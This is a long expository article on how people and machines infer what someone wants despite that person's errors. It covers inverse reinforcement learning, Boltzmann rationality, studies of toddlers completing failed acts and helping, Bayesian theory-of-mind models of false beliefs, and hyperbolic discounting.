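# How People Infer What Others Want Despite Their Mistakes, and Whether Machines Can Do the Same

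## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

People constantly work out what others want by watching what they do, and they often succeed even when the other person forgets, misjudges or gives in to temptation. Cognitive scientists study how people do this. Economists and machine-learning researchers have built algorithms for the same task, partly because a machine meant to help someone needs a description of what that person wants, which is hard to write by hand.

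People's mistakes make it hard to infer what they want from what they do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A standard algorithm given only a record of the smoking infers that this person loves it, while a friend who has watched them throw away half-full packets and buy new ones the next morning can see the conflict.

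### Rewards, policies and planners

A *reward function* describes what a person wants by giving each outcome or action a numerical value. A *policy* is a full description of what the person does in each situation. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term *planner* for whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including all the person's errors. The smoker's reward function might put a smoke-free day well above a day with cigarettes, while their policy is to light up after nearly every meal. Their planner must then contain something, perhaps a craving, that leads them to smoke despite that preference. An *observer*, human or machine, sees some of the person's behaviour and has to guess the reward function, the planner and the rest of the policy.

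*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy that scores well on it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The assumption that behaviour is optimal has caused much of the difficulty since, because people make mistakes. Cognitive scientists use a closely related method, *inverse planning*, to model *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others. Inverse planning infers someone's goals or beliefs by working out which ones would have led a planner to the observed actions.

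Inferring a reward function has advantages over copying behaviour. A machine that copied the smoker would copy the smoking. A reward function also carries over to new circumstances, since a machine can compute a new policy from it when the environment changes. Inferring rewards works at scale for drivers' choice of routes, where people mostly know what they want. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of the approach, a model of route preferences that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

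The usual way to set up the inference is Bayes' rule, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied to reward functions:

P(reward function | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last term is the prior, how plausible the observer found that reward function before seeing any behaviour. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that someone with those wants would have acted this way. The result is a probability distribution over many reward functions, which suits the problem because several quite different sets of wants can usually explain the same few actions. The likelihood depends on the planner, because calculating how likely someone who wants to quit smoking is to have a cigarette requires an assumption about how wants turn into behaviour.

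### Nine cigarettes out of ten

The most common assumption is the *noisy-rational model*, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Better actions are exponentially more likely, and errors are otherwise random. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is 0, the person picks at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the best option. "Value" includes both the immediate pleasure of an action and its later consequences, so the smoker's cough and the cost of smoking are part of it.

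Suppose the smoker has ten occasions to smoke and lights up on nine. With only two options, the model ties the odds directly to the difference in value:

P(smoke) / P(abstain) = exp(β × [value of smoking − value of abstaining]) = 9

Taking logarithms gives β × (difference in value) = ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of smoking. The data determine only this product, so the difference is 2.2 units if β is 1 and 4.4 if β is 0.5. But because β is never negative in this model, a person who smokes more often than not must prefer smoking, whatever the value of β.

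Watching for longer makes the observer more confident without correcting the error. After ten occasions, a rough 95% interval for the scaled difference runs from about 0.1 to 4.3, so the observer should be quite unsure how strong the preference is. After 900 cigarettes on 1,000 occasions, the interval narrows to about 2.0 to 2.4, but the observer is as wrong about the smoker's wishes as before. The error doesn't show up in the model's predictions either, because it predicts a cigarette on nine occasions in ten, which matches what the smoker does. Evans and colleagues point out that a model can predict a person well and still fail to identify what the person values.

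Economists use the same formula but explain it differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always picks the best option, and choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them, such as rain or a late bus. Ramachandran and Amir attribute the randomness to imperfect skill at choosing. Neither explanation fits the smoker very well, because the smoking comes from something regular, present at every meal, that works against what the smoker wants.

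### Random noise and systematic error

Someone who means to order tea but occasionally asks for coffee by mistake is making a random error. With enough observations, their preference for tea becomes clear despite these mistakes. A *systematic error* goes in a predictable direction, so more observations don't average it out. Examples include giving too much weight to immediate rewards, which economists often model as hyperbolic discounting, and holding a false belief for years. If a systematic error repeatedly keeps someone from an option they prefer, the noisy-rational observer will eventually conclude that they never preferred it.

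To test how much harm the wrong model of irrationality does, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various irrationalities and compared two observers, one with the correct model of the irrationality and one that always assumed noisy rationality. The loss in accuracy from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences in accuracy between irrationalities. In one case, a short-sighted simulated person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too many steps away for them to consider. The observer that assumes noisy rationality infers from this path that the far reward cannot be much better than the near one. The simulated worlds were small and artificial, and the well-informed observer was told the type and degree of irrationality, which no observer of a real person is told. Still, the results suggest that irrational behaviour can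 be quite informative to an observer who knows what kind of irrationality it is.

The assumption that people act near-optimally has nonetheless lasted. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, attribute this to convenience, because the assumption is false as psychology but supports algorithms that scale up and generalise. It is also standard in training language models from human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns from their choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that developers typically fix β at a single value for every person and every comparison, which treats a predictable bias as noise.

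### Giving a choice less weight, or working out what it reveals

An observer who suspects an error can *down-weight* the choice, treating it as weaker evidence, or *correct* it, working out what the choice reveals given the error behind it.

In the noisy-rational model, the observer down-weights the smoker's choices by lowering β. Suppose the observer considers just two possibilities, equally likely at the start: the smoker values smoking one unit above abstaining, or one unit below. With β = 1, nine cigarettes and one abstention favour the first possibility by about 3,000 to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds fall to about 2.2 to 1, but they still favour a love of smoking, and 90 cigarettes on 100 occasions bring them back to 3,000 to 1. Lowering β equally for all of the smoker's choices therefore means the observer needs more evidence to reach the same mistaken conclusion.

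An observer can do better by distrusting only some of the choices. Horter and colleagues use a language model to estimate, for each comparison, how likely it is that a cognitive bias shaped the person's choice, and they lower β for that comparison accordingly. For the smoker, this would mean setting β near zero for the nine cigarettes and leaving it at 1 for the one abstention. The odds would then favour a wish to abstain by about 2.7 to 1. This reverses the answer, but the observer had to know beforehand which choices were errors. The new answer also rests on one occasion out of ten, because the cigarettes now count for almost nothing.

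An observer who corrects for a smoker's mistakes can still use the smoking as evidence of what the person wants. This takes an *error model*, an account of how the person's behaviour departs from what would best serve their wants. Suppose the observer has reason to think that craving adds 3 to the scaled value of smoking at the moment of choice, without being part of what the smoker wants. Someone with that craving and no preference either way would smoke on about 95 occasions in 100. This person smokes on only 90, which is evidence that they prefer not to smoke. Their behaviour implies a scaled difference of 2.2 in favour of smoking, and subtracting the effect of craving gives 2.2 − 3 = −0.8, a preference for not smoking.

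The result depends on the figure of 3 for craving. If craving adds only 1, the same sum gives 1.2 in favour of smoking. The friend cannot tell from the ten occasions which figure is right, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The friend also assumes, without noticing, that the craving is an error, when it could be one more thing the smoker wants. This is a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a want and what counts as an error that no one can establish from behaviour alone.

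### Do people reason by inverse planning?

An observer could reason this way, but whether people do anything like it is an empirical question. Much of the later work builds on *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), which opens with the example of a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. She might be moving erratically towards the place she was going all along, or she might have changed her mind or had an errand to finish first.

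Baker and colleagues turned these explanations into competing models and tested them on short animations. Participants watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three possible goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched the animation until it paused partway and rated how likely each goal was, across 99 clips. Their ratings took into account the routes the alien had passed up. If it walked around a wall that had a gap, they doubted that it was heading for the goal straight through the gap. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting place.

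Three of the models were inverse planners built on the noisy-rational formula. One assumed a single fixed goal, one allowed the goal to change along the way, and one allowed a stop before the final goal. The fourth model was a rule of thumb based only on the latest move. The table gives each model's correlation with the participants' average judgements.

| Model | Judging the goal midway | Judging it in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
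|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb reached 0.96 on the same clips, which makes the 0.97 less impressive. The two gave different answers mainly in clips where the latest move was ambiguous and only the earlier path revealed the goal. In the third experiment they tied at 0.54, and only the inverse planner that allowed for a stop on the way clearly beat the rule of thumb, scoring 0.96. Baker and colleagues leave open the question of how people choose between thinking in terms of changing goals and thinking in terms of stops on the way.

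The single-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, so it fitted best with a low β, which makes it a down-weighting observer. People's judgements were closer to those of the models that could explain the detour as a change of mind or an errand. That is some evidence that people look for an explanation before they dismiss behaviour as random. But an alien that changes its mind or runs an errand is not making a mistake, so the result doesn't show how people interpret mistakes. Twelve years later, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) observed in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* that models in this tradition still generally treated people as mostly optimal, although human observers plainly know that others make mistakes.

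### Copying the human method

People cope with each other's errors every day, so perhaps machines could use the same methods. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, recommend that engineers take inspiration from how humans deal with other humans. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, note that people can infer a goal from actions that fail to reach it, and ask how to give machines a similar ability. This matters beyond route planning, because one approach to keeping advanced AI under control, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano outlined in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, is to have the system observe its user, infer the user's preferences, and then try to make the world better by those preferences. If such a system used the noisy-rational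 model, it would infer that the smoker wants to smoke and would provide cigarettes.

The proposal depends on three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that people infer what others want by correcting for their mistakes, not just by ignoring odd behaviour. The second is that these inferences are accurate. The third is that a machine can reproduce what people do.

The fact that people infer what others want doesn't mean they do it well. Baker and colleagues compared their models with human judgements, so a high correlation shows that a model's inferences match people's, whether or not people are right. Evans and colleagues also used human judgements as their standard. They explicitly assumed that people are expert at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations, and listed finding an alternative standard as a priority for further work. The smoker's friend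 may well be right that the smoker wants to quit. But the friend may also think that nobody could sincerely want to smoke. The friend would then wrongly conclude that a contented smoker wants to quit, and a machine that faithfully copied the friend would make the same mistake.

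## How observers recognise the goal behind a failed attempt

Failed attempts are among the easiest mistakes to interpret. Suppose a man jabs at a button with a stick three times and misses to the left, to the right and above. An observer who asks what he was trying to do can infer that he was aiming for the button, because the misses surround it. An observer who copied him would miss too, and one who ignored the jabs because they achieved nothing would learn nothing from them. Developmental psychologists have studied how early in life people infer goals from failed attempts, and cognitive scientists have tried to model how adults do so.

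### Toddlers who finish what an adult could not

The man with the stick comes from Meltzoff's experiment with 40 children aged 18 months, reported in *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995). The laboratory built five toys that no child could have seen before, including a dumbbell that comes apart under a hard pull, a box with a recessed button and a stick to press it with, and a loop that fits over a prong. Ten children watched an experimenter complete the intended action with each toy three times. Another ten watched him try and fail three times, with his hand slipping off the dumbbell, for example, or the loop dropping beside the prong. He didn't mention failing or show it on his face. A third group watched him handle the toys for just as long without attempting anything in particular, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

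The children who had seen only failures produced the intended act with an average of 4.0 of the five toys, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen the act succeed and 1.0 and 1.2 for the two control groups. The children who had seen failures needed little trial and error. They took about five seconds on average to produce the act, and eight of the ten did it with the first toy. They could have copied the failed attempts instead, since children of this age readily copy pointless movements. In the group that saw the toys merely handled, nine of the ten children reproduced at least one of the experimenter's arbitrary actions.

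Meltzoff tested whether the movements alone suggest the ending, whoever or whatever makes them. He built a device with pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled outwards and slipped off, much as a hand would. Of 30 children who watched a person fail, 60% then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of 30 who watched the device. Both groups had watched attentively and neither seemed frightened. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers interpret people, but not machines, in terms of goals. He left open two ways the children might have recognised the experimenter's goal. They may have credited the experimenter with an intention, a state of mind that caused the movements, or they may only have seen the pulling as directed at getting the dumbbell apart, without thinking about his mind.

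Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in *Re-enacting intended acts*, replicated the basic result with 18-month-olds, but found that 12-month-olds seldom completed the failed acts. The result also depends on how children see the attempt. When Bellagamba, Laghi and colleagues (2012), in *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation*, showed the failures on video, even 24-month-olds didn't often complete the acts.

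### What the toys give away

A child who finishes a failed act may have worked out what the adult wanted, or may have worked out what the toy is for. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, pointed out that Meltzoff's failed attempts revealed more about the toys than his control demonstrations did. In one failed attempt, the beads touch the rim of the cylinder before falling outside it, whereas in the control they land on the table away from the cylinder. Seeing the beads touch the rim could be enough to give a child the idea of dropping them in.

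Huang and colleagues tested this with replicas of the five toys and two new demonstrations. In one, the child saw each toy's starting and finished states, but a screen hid what the experimenter did in between. In the other, the experimenter held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds, for instance the loop in front of the prong, and then put them back. Each group had ten children. The table shows the share of trials in which children performed the intended act within 20 seconds.

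| What the child saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Start and finish only | – | 48% | 39% |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48% |
| Unrelated handling | 20% | 25% | – |
| No demonstration | 24% | – | – |

Children who saw failed attempts did not do significantly better than children who saw either of the new demonstrations. The gap between failed and full demonstrations also widened when Huang and colleagues counted only the first thing each child did with a toy. In the first experiment, 60% of first actions were the intended act after a full demonstration, but only 32% after a failed one. If the children had understood immediately what the adult was trying to do, one would expect more of them to do it first. Huang and colleagues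 suggest that the children first explored the toys, found out what the toys could do, and then produced the act.

This is a problem for Meltzoff's interpretation, but the groups were too small to settle the matter. In the experiment with 19-month-olds, the difference between 54% and 48% has a 95% interval of roughly −19 to 31 percentage points, so seeing an attempt could still have helped quite a lot. The new demonstrations also give more clues to the goal than they seem to. A child who sees the finished state has learned the outcome, which children in the failed-attempt group had to get from somewhere else. Someone who holds a loop in front of a prong for ten seconds also looks rather like they are about to hang it there.

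The pincers result is the hardest one for the leaner explanation to account for. Huang and colleagues' point about parts coming close together applies to four of the toys but not to the dumbbell, which starts in one piece. Children pulled the dumbbell apart six times as often after watching a person as after watching the pincers. However, Huang and Charman (2005) found that infants did about as well after a video of the objects moving as after one that emphasised how the objects moved in failed attempts. It is therefore unclear from the toy studies how much of the children's success comes from understanding the adult and how much from understanding the toy.

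### Opening the cabinet

Helping is a better test in one respect, because the helpful act can be quite different from anything the adult is doing. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, put 24 children aged 18 months in ten situations where a man they had just met was having trouble. In the best known, he carries a stack of magazines to a cabinet and, with his hands full, bumps into its closed doors. Finishing his movement would just push the magazines against the doors, so to help him a child has to open them.

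Each situation had a control version that looked similar but contained no such problem. In the cabinet control, the man bumped into the doors while trying to lift the magazines onto the top of the cabinet. In the marker control, he threw the marker on the floor on purpose instead of dropping it. Each child saw five situations in the problem version and the other five in the control version, so each comparison was between two separate groups of 12 children.

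In six of the ten situations, including the cabinet, the children helped significantly more in the problem version. In 84% of cases they helped within the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at them or said anything about his difficulty. He never asked for help or rewarded it. All but two of the children helped at least once.

The man bumped against the cabinet door in both the main and control versions of the task, and only his goal differed. This counts against the idea that the bump alone prompts toddlers to open the door. Another task required the children to know something he didn't. A spoon had fallen through a hole in a box, and he was trying to reach it through the hole, unaware of a flap on the side. Children opened the flap for him, but less often if he had thrown the spoon in deliberately.

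In the four remaining situations the children helped no more than in the controls. This is hard to interpret, because helping takes willingness and know-how as well as an understanding of the goal. The same problem affects the comparison with chimpanzees. Warneken and Tomasello tested three young chimpanzees that humans had raised. All three fetched objects that a familiar caretaker was reaching for, but they didn't reliably help with obstacles, wrong results or wrong methods, even when the researchers added two tasks that made the problem more obvious. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes both the goal and the remedy easy to see. A lack of willingness probably doesn't fully explain the chimpanzees' failures to help, since Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, later found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees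 helped an unfamiliar human as much as human infants did, with or without a reward.

The review *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* lists studies from Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru that found toddlers helping, at somewhat different rates. In all these experiments, the failure is brief and physical, and the person keeps trying. A man whose hands are full, for example, hasn't misjudged what he wants or been tempted away from it. The toddlers show that people can use a failure as evidence of someone's goal from a very young age, but only for the failures that are easiest to interpret.

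### A planner that can fail in three places

MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* also opens with the cabinet scene. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers whose work it describes, says the long-term aim is to "reverse-engineer 18-month-old human common-sense". That requires more than observing that toddlers recognise the goal. To apply Bayes' rule to a failed attempt, an observer needs a planner that fails in the ways people do.

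Alanqary and colleagues built such a planner for adults' inferences. It has three stages between what an agent wants and what it does, and something can go wrong at each:

true goal → goal the agent pursues → plan → actions

The first stage is the goal, where an agent may confuse what it wants with something similar and then competently pursue the wrong thing. For example, someone who wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks may think the word is spelled "paer" and set out to build that.

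At the second stage the agent makes a plan, but it can search only a limited number of steps ahead. It starts on a plan that looks promising, then plans again from wherever it ends up. This saves effort and usually works, but it fails when an early step prevents a later one, as when someone pulls the front door shut with the keys still inside.

The third stage is carrying out the plan. An agent with the right goal and a good plan may still do something it didn't mean to, such as picking up the wrong block. Of the three kinds of error, only this one resembles the random noise in the noisy-rational model.

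The observer considers each goal the agent might have and adds up all the routes by which an agent with that goal could have produced the observed actions:

P(actions | true goal) = Σ P(pursued goal | true goal) × P(plan | pursued goal) × P(actions | plan)

The sum runs over every goal the agent might have pursued and every plan it might have made. This form is simplified, since the agent replans as it goes. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into a probability for each possible true goal.

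A maze with two gems illustrates what the second stage adds. The blue gem is in the open. The red gem is behind a locked door on the left. A second locked door, on the right and closer to the agent, leads to a dead end beside the red gem. There is one key, which works once, and the agent uses it on the right-hand door.

A noisy-rational planner takes the later consequences of every action into account. Suppose that wasting the key is 10 units worse than using it properly for an agent who wants the red gem, while for an agent who wants the blue gem, the trip to the door is a detour that is 6 units worse than the alternative. With two options and β = 1, the red-seeker would make this mistake about once in 22,000 times and the blue-seeker about once in 400. The observer therefore infers, at odds of 55 to 1, that the agent wants the blue gem. Giving the action less weight by setting β = 0.1 lowers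 the odds to about 1.3 to 1 but doesn't correct the inference, which still favours blue.

Now suppose the observer allows for an agent that plans only a few steps ahead. If such an agent wants the red gem, it might choose the nearer door, say three times in ten, because that door seems to lead straight to the gem. If the blue-seeker's chance stays at one in 400, the odds are now about 120 to 1 in favour of red. The observer corrects for the error by treating the wasted key as strong evidence that the agent wanted the red gem, even though wasting it put that gem out of reach.

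The first stage also helps explain the misspelt word. Suppose the agent stacks its blocks from the bottom up, starting with the last letter, and puts down R, then E, then A, then P. If it meant to build "pear", it made a mistake when it placed the E, and two more when it added the A and the P instead of removing the E. An observer who considers only slips, and expects one in every 20 moves, has to assume three in a row, which happens about once in 8,000 times. If people confuse a word with a similar spelling even once in 50 times, a single mix-up at the start is 160 times more likely.

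### The locked gem and the misspelt word

Alanqary and colleagues compared this model with people's judgements in two experiments. In the first, people watched an agent move through mazes of gems and locked doors and judged which gem it was after. The analysis covered 18 observers and 16 trajectories. In some trajectories, the agent left itself unable to reach its goal. People kept naming the gem it had been trying to get, whereas the noisy-rational model shifted towards a gem the agent could still reach.

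The second experiment used the word-stacking task and analysed data from 27 observers. When the agent built "paer", they inferred that it wanted "pear". The full model's answers correlated with people's at 0.87 and 0.86 in the two experiments. It matched people better overall than either the noisy-rational model or a reduced version that lacked part of the account of errors, but it did slightly worse on action slips. This may be because an observer with several explanations for every error can find meaning in a meaningless one.

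The locked-out agent is the most telling result, because the two kinds of observer give different answers there and people agree with the one that corrects for mistakes. Baker and colleagues' aliens made no mistakes, so they could not provide this test. But the result comes from only 18 people, and the researchers scripted the errors, so observers saw only kinds of mistake that the model already contained. Real failures don't come sorted into these kinds, and an observer that knew only these three errors could not explain a fourth.

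The fit is also weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.87 suggests. Alanqary and colleagues set the model's parameters, such as how often the agent slips, to match the same human judgements they then used to assess it. Some of the agreement comes from this tuning, though it can't account for all of it, since one structure with the same three stages worked in both a maze and a spelling task. The fit is therefore little evidence of how well the model would predict the judgements of a new group of people watching new mistakes.

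Observers also chose from a short list of possible gems or words, so they could sometimes guess the goal without considering how the agent went wrong. Anyone who sees "paer" and has "pear" among the options can choose it because the two look alike. This is Huang and colleagues' objection about the toys, applied to adults. It applies less to the locked-out agent, because a wasted key doesn't look like a red gem. Even there, an observer might simply pick whichever gem the agent had been heading for before it got stuck.

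Studies still commonly give observers a short list of possible goals. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), a preregistered study of people judging what someone is building out of blocks, the model's judgements of goals and actions had a correlation of 0.88 with people's and clearly beat simple rules of thumb. This is some evidence that people do more than match appearances, but the observers had only two possible structures to choose from when judging goals, and the study concerned the manipulation of objects in general, not mistakes. Outside the laboratory, people have to think of the possible goals themselves. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses this problem with a two-step method. Cues in the scene first suggest some candidate goals, and Bayesian inference then filters them. Mistakes make the first step harder, because a misleading action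 can keep the right goal from coming to mind.

### Goals that cannot be reached

*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) reports a larger, independent experiment that bears on the case of the locked-out agent. It used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse but can't pull them, so a box in the wrong place may be stuck there for good. The 95 people in the analysis first tried to solve 23 puzzles themselves, nine of them impossible, and could press a button to give up. They then saw the same maps with two marked positions and judged which of them another player was pushing the box towards. In many cases the player could reach only one of the two.

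Before the player had moved, people leaned towards the goal that was possible, giving it a probability of 0.59 on average. Zhang and colleagues found that they could describe these starting assumptions with a simple rule. Each goal gets a difficulty score of 5 plus the length of its shortest solution, and an impossible goal counts as being as hard as the hardest possible one, with a length of 26. The probability of goal A is then

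P(A) = difficulty of B / (difficulty of A + difficulty of B)

If A takes five moves and B is impossible, the scores are 10 and 31, and A's probability is 31/41, or about 0.76. The rule's predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.91. The rule gives an impossible goal a low probability, but never zero. If an observer gave it a probability of zero, no later action could raise that probability.

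On the maps designed to test the effect of actions, people initially gave the possible goal a probability of 0.56. This rose to 0.81 when the player took a step towards it, and fell to 0.24 when the player stepped towards the impossible goal, leaving 0.76 for the impossible one. A step towards the possible goal therefore multiplied its odds by about 3.3, and a step towards the impossible goal multiplied its odds by about 4. Once people had seen an informative action, whether the goal was achievable made almost no difference to their judgements.

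Zhang and colleagues then compared several planners that the observers might have had in mind. One works out a complete solution before moving. Another looks a limited distance ahead and plans as it goes, much like the agent in Alanqary and colleagues' second stage. This second planner matched people's judgements far better, and it did as well as, or better than, estimates based on how the participants themselves had played. It also described the players reasonably well, although it took about 36 steps to give up on an impossible puzzle, while participants took about 15 on average.

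This supports the middle stage of the three-part model with more people and a different puzzle, and the agreement doesn't depend on matching letters or shapes. However, the observers chose between only two goals and judged the player on a single informative step, before the attempt had visibly failed.

An observer can also get these answers right without recognising any mistake. If they don't notice that a goal is impossible, they will suppose that someone stepping towards it wants to reach it, and they will be right because they have made the same error as the player. In MIT CSAIL's article, Mansinghka describes the engineering version of this as an advantage: to infer someone's goals, "you don't need to think further ahead than they do." The Sokoban participants had already played the same maps, so many of them probably knew which goals were impossible, but their slight initial preference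 for the possible goal on these maps suggests that some didn't know or that they gave it little thought. Sharing the player's short-sightedness would also stop helping an observer once the two overlooked different things. To test whether people can correct for an error they don't share, an experiment has to give the observer knowledge that the person acting lacks.

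## How observers allow for false beliefs and temptation

When someone walks across town to a noodle shop that has closed for the day, an observer who knows it is closed can still learn what that person wants. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on whether the person wants noodles and, independently, on whether they think the shop is open. A person who wants noodles and thinks the shop is open sets off towards it nine times in ten. Anyone else goes that way one time in ten, for some unrelated reason. By Bayes' rule, seeing the person set off raises the probability that they want noodles from 0.5 to 0.83.

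The walk is evidence of what the person wants only because they may have mistakenly thought the shop was open. If they knew it was closed, wanting noodles would give them no reason to go there, and the probability that they wanted noodles would stay at 0.5. If they were sure it was open, that probability would rise to 0.9. The walk also raises the probability that the person thought the shop was open from 0.5 to 0.83. An observer who assumed that everyone knows which shops are open would have to attribute the walk to chance.

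Temptation is harder to interpret than a false belief, because someone who gives in to it may know every relevant fact. The observer then has to decide whether the person's plan or their eventual choice better reflects what they want.

### The truck that wasn't there

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which observers knew more than the person they watched. In the main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks: Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. The campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

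The observers could see both trucks all along, and neither sold Mexican food. They judged that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot.

The model that Baker and colleagues built to explain these judgements infers wants and beliefs together. For a single step, it works like this:

P(wants, beliefs, view, situation | action) ∝ P(action | wants, new belief) × P(new belief | view, old belief) × P(view | situation) × P(wants, old belief, situation)

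The last term is the observer's initial belief about what the student wants, what he expects and where the trucks are. The model then updates the student's beliefs based on what he can see from where he stands. Finally, it uses the noisy-rational formula, with a small penalty for every step he takes, to calculate how likely his next step would be given those beliefs and wants.

Looking behind the building takes effort, so how strongly the student must prefer Mexican food to make the walk depends on how likely he thinks the Mexican truck is to be there. Suppose the effort lowers his utility by 2 units. If he thinks there is an even chance that the truck is there, the walk is worthwhile if he prefers Mexican to Korean by more than 4 units. If he thinks the chance is only one in ten, he must prefer it by more than 20. An observer who sees only the walk can't tell which is the case, because he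 could have a mild preference and think the truck is likely to be there, or a strong preference and think it is unlikely.

In the first experiment, 16 people from a volunteer pool at MIT rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start, across 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people recruited online had to work out where three food carts were from the way a person searched for them. They knew which carts he liked best and second best, and that either of those might be closed. If he looked in the north hall, then the west hall, then went back to the north, people overwhelmingly concluded that his favourite was in the west but closed, and that his second choice was in the north.

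The table compares the full model with three simpler ones. Each figure is a correlation with people's average judgements on scenarios not used to set the model's parameters, so this is a fairer test than the one Alanqary and colleagues used.

| Model | What the student wants | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes he knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
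| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that assumes the student knows everything was useless for predicting people's judgements of his beliefs, as expected, but it was also worse than the full model at predicting their judgements of what he wanted. This is good evidence that people allow for someone's false beliefs when they work out what he wants. The movement-only model predicted judgements of belief about as well as the full model, though it does not represent beliefs. However, its weights were fitted to people's answers, and even with a new set of 48 weights for the second experiment, it did much worse than the full model there.

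The 0.91 correlation for wants is less impressive than it looks, because the model mainly predicted differences between seven types of scenario. People's ratings of wants hardly varied among scenarios of the same type. When Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for the 73 individual scenarios had almost no relation to those ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07).

Although the student is wrong about the Mexican truck, he looks for it efficiently and changes his mind as soon as he sees the evidence. The researchers produced 78 scenarios and left five out of the analysis because no rational agent would have behaved as the student did in them. The experiment therefore shows how people allow for ignorance in someone who otherwise reasons well. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume rationality even where it is absent, which could be why demonstrations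 of human irrationality seem so surprising. An observer who made this assumption would misread the behavior of someone who gives in to temptation.

### Preferring $100 today and $110 next month

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, concludes that temptation requires a different kind of model from false belief. In its example of a smoker who wants to quit, cravings change what the smoker wants at that moment. The textbook rejects the alternative that each craving creates a brief false belief that smoking is worth it, because a rational agent's beliefs change only in response to evidence, and a craving provides no new evidence about the world.

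The best-known model is *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a payoff d days away the weight

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts the future. Take k = 1 per day, a very steep rate that keeps the arithmetic simple, and offer someone $100 on one day or $110 the day after.

| When the money comes | Value of $100 | Value of $110 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 100 | 55 | $100 |
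| Day 30 or day 31 | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |

When asked today about next month, this person plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, when the $100 is available immediately, they take it instead. Their preference switches nine days before the $100 is due, when both options are worth exactly 10. Under the exponential discounting that economists traditionally assume, each extra day reduces a payoff's value by the same proportion, whether the wait is now or next month, so someone who discounts this way has no reason to abandon the plan.

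O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), use a simpler version in which a single *present-bias factor* reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. They imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. With a present-bias factor of 0.8, the two options feel like 5.6 and 6.4 hours at that point, so the shorter job looks better. On 1 April, the seven hours count in full while the eight still feel like 6.4, so the person puts the work off.

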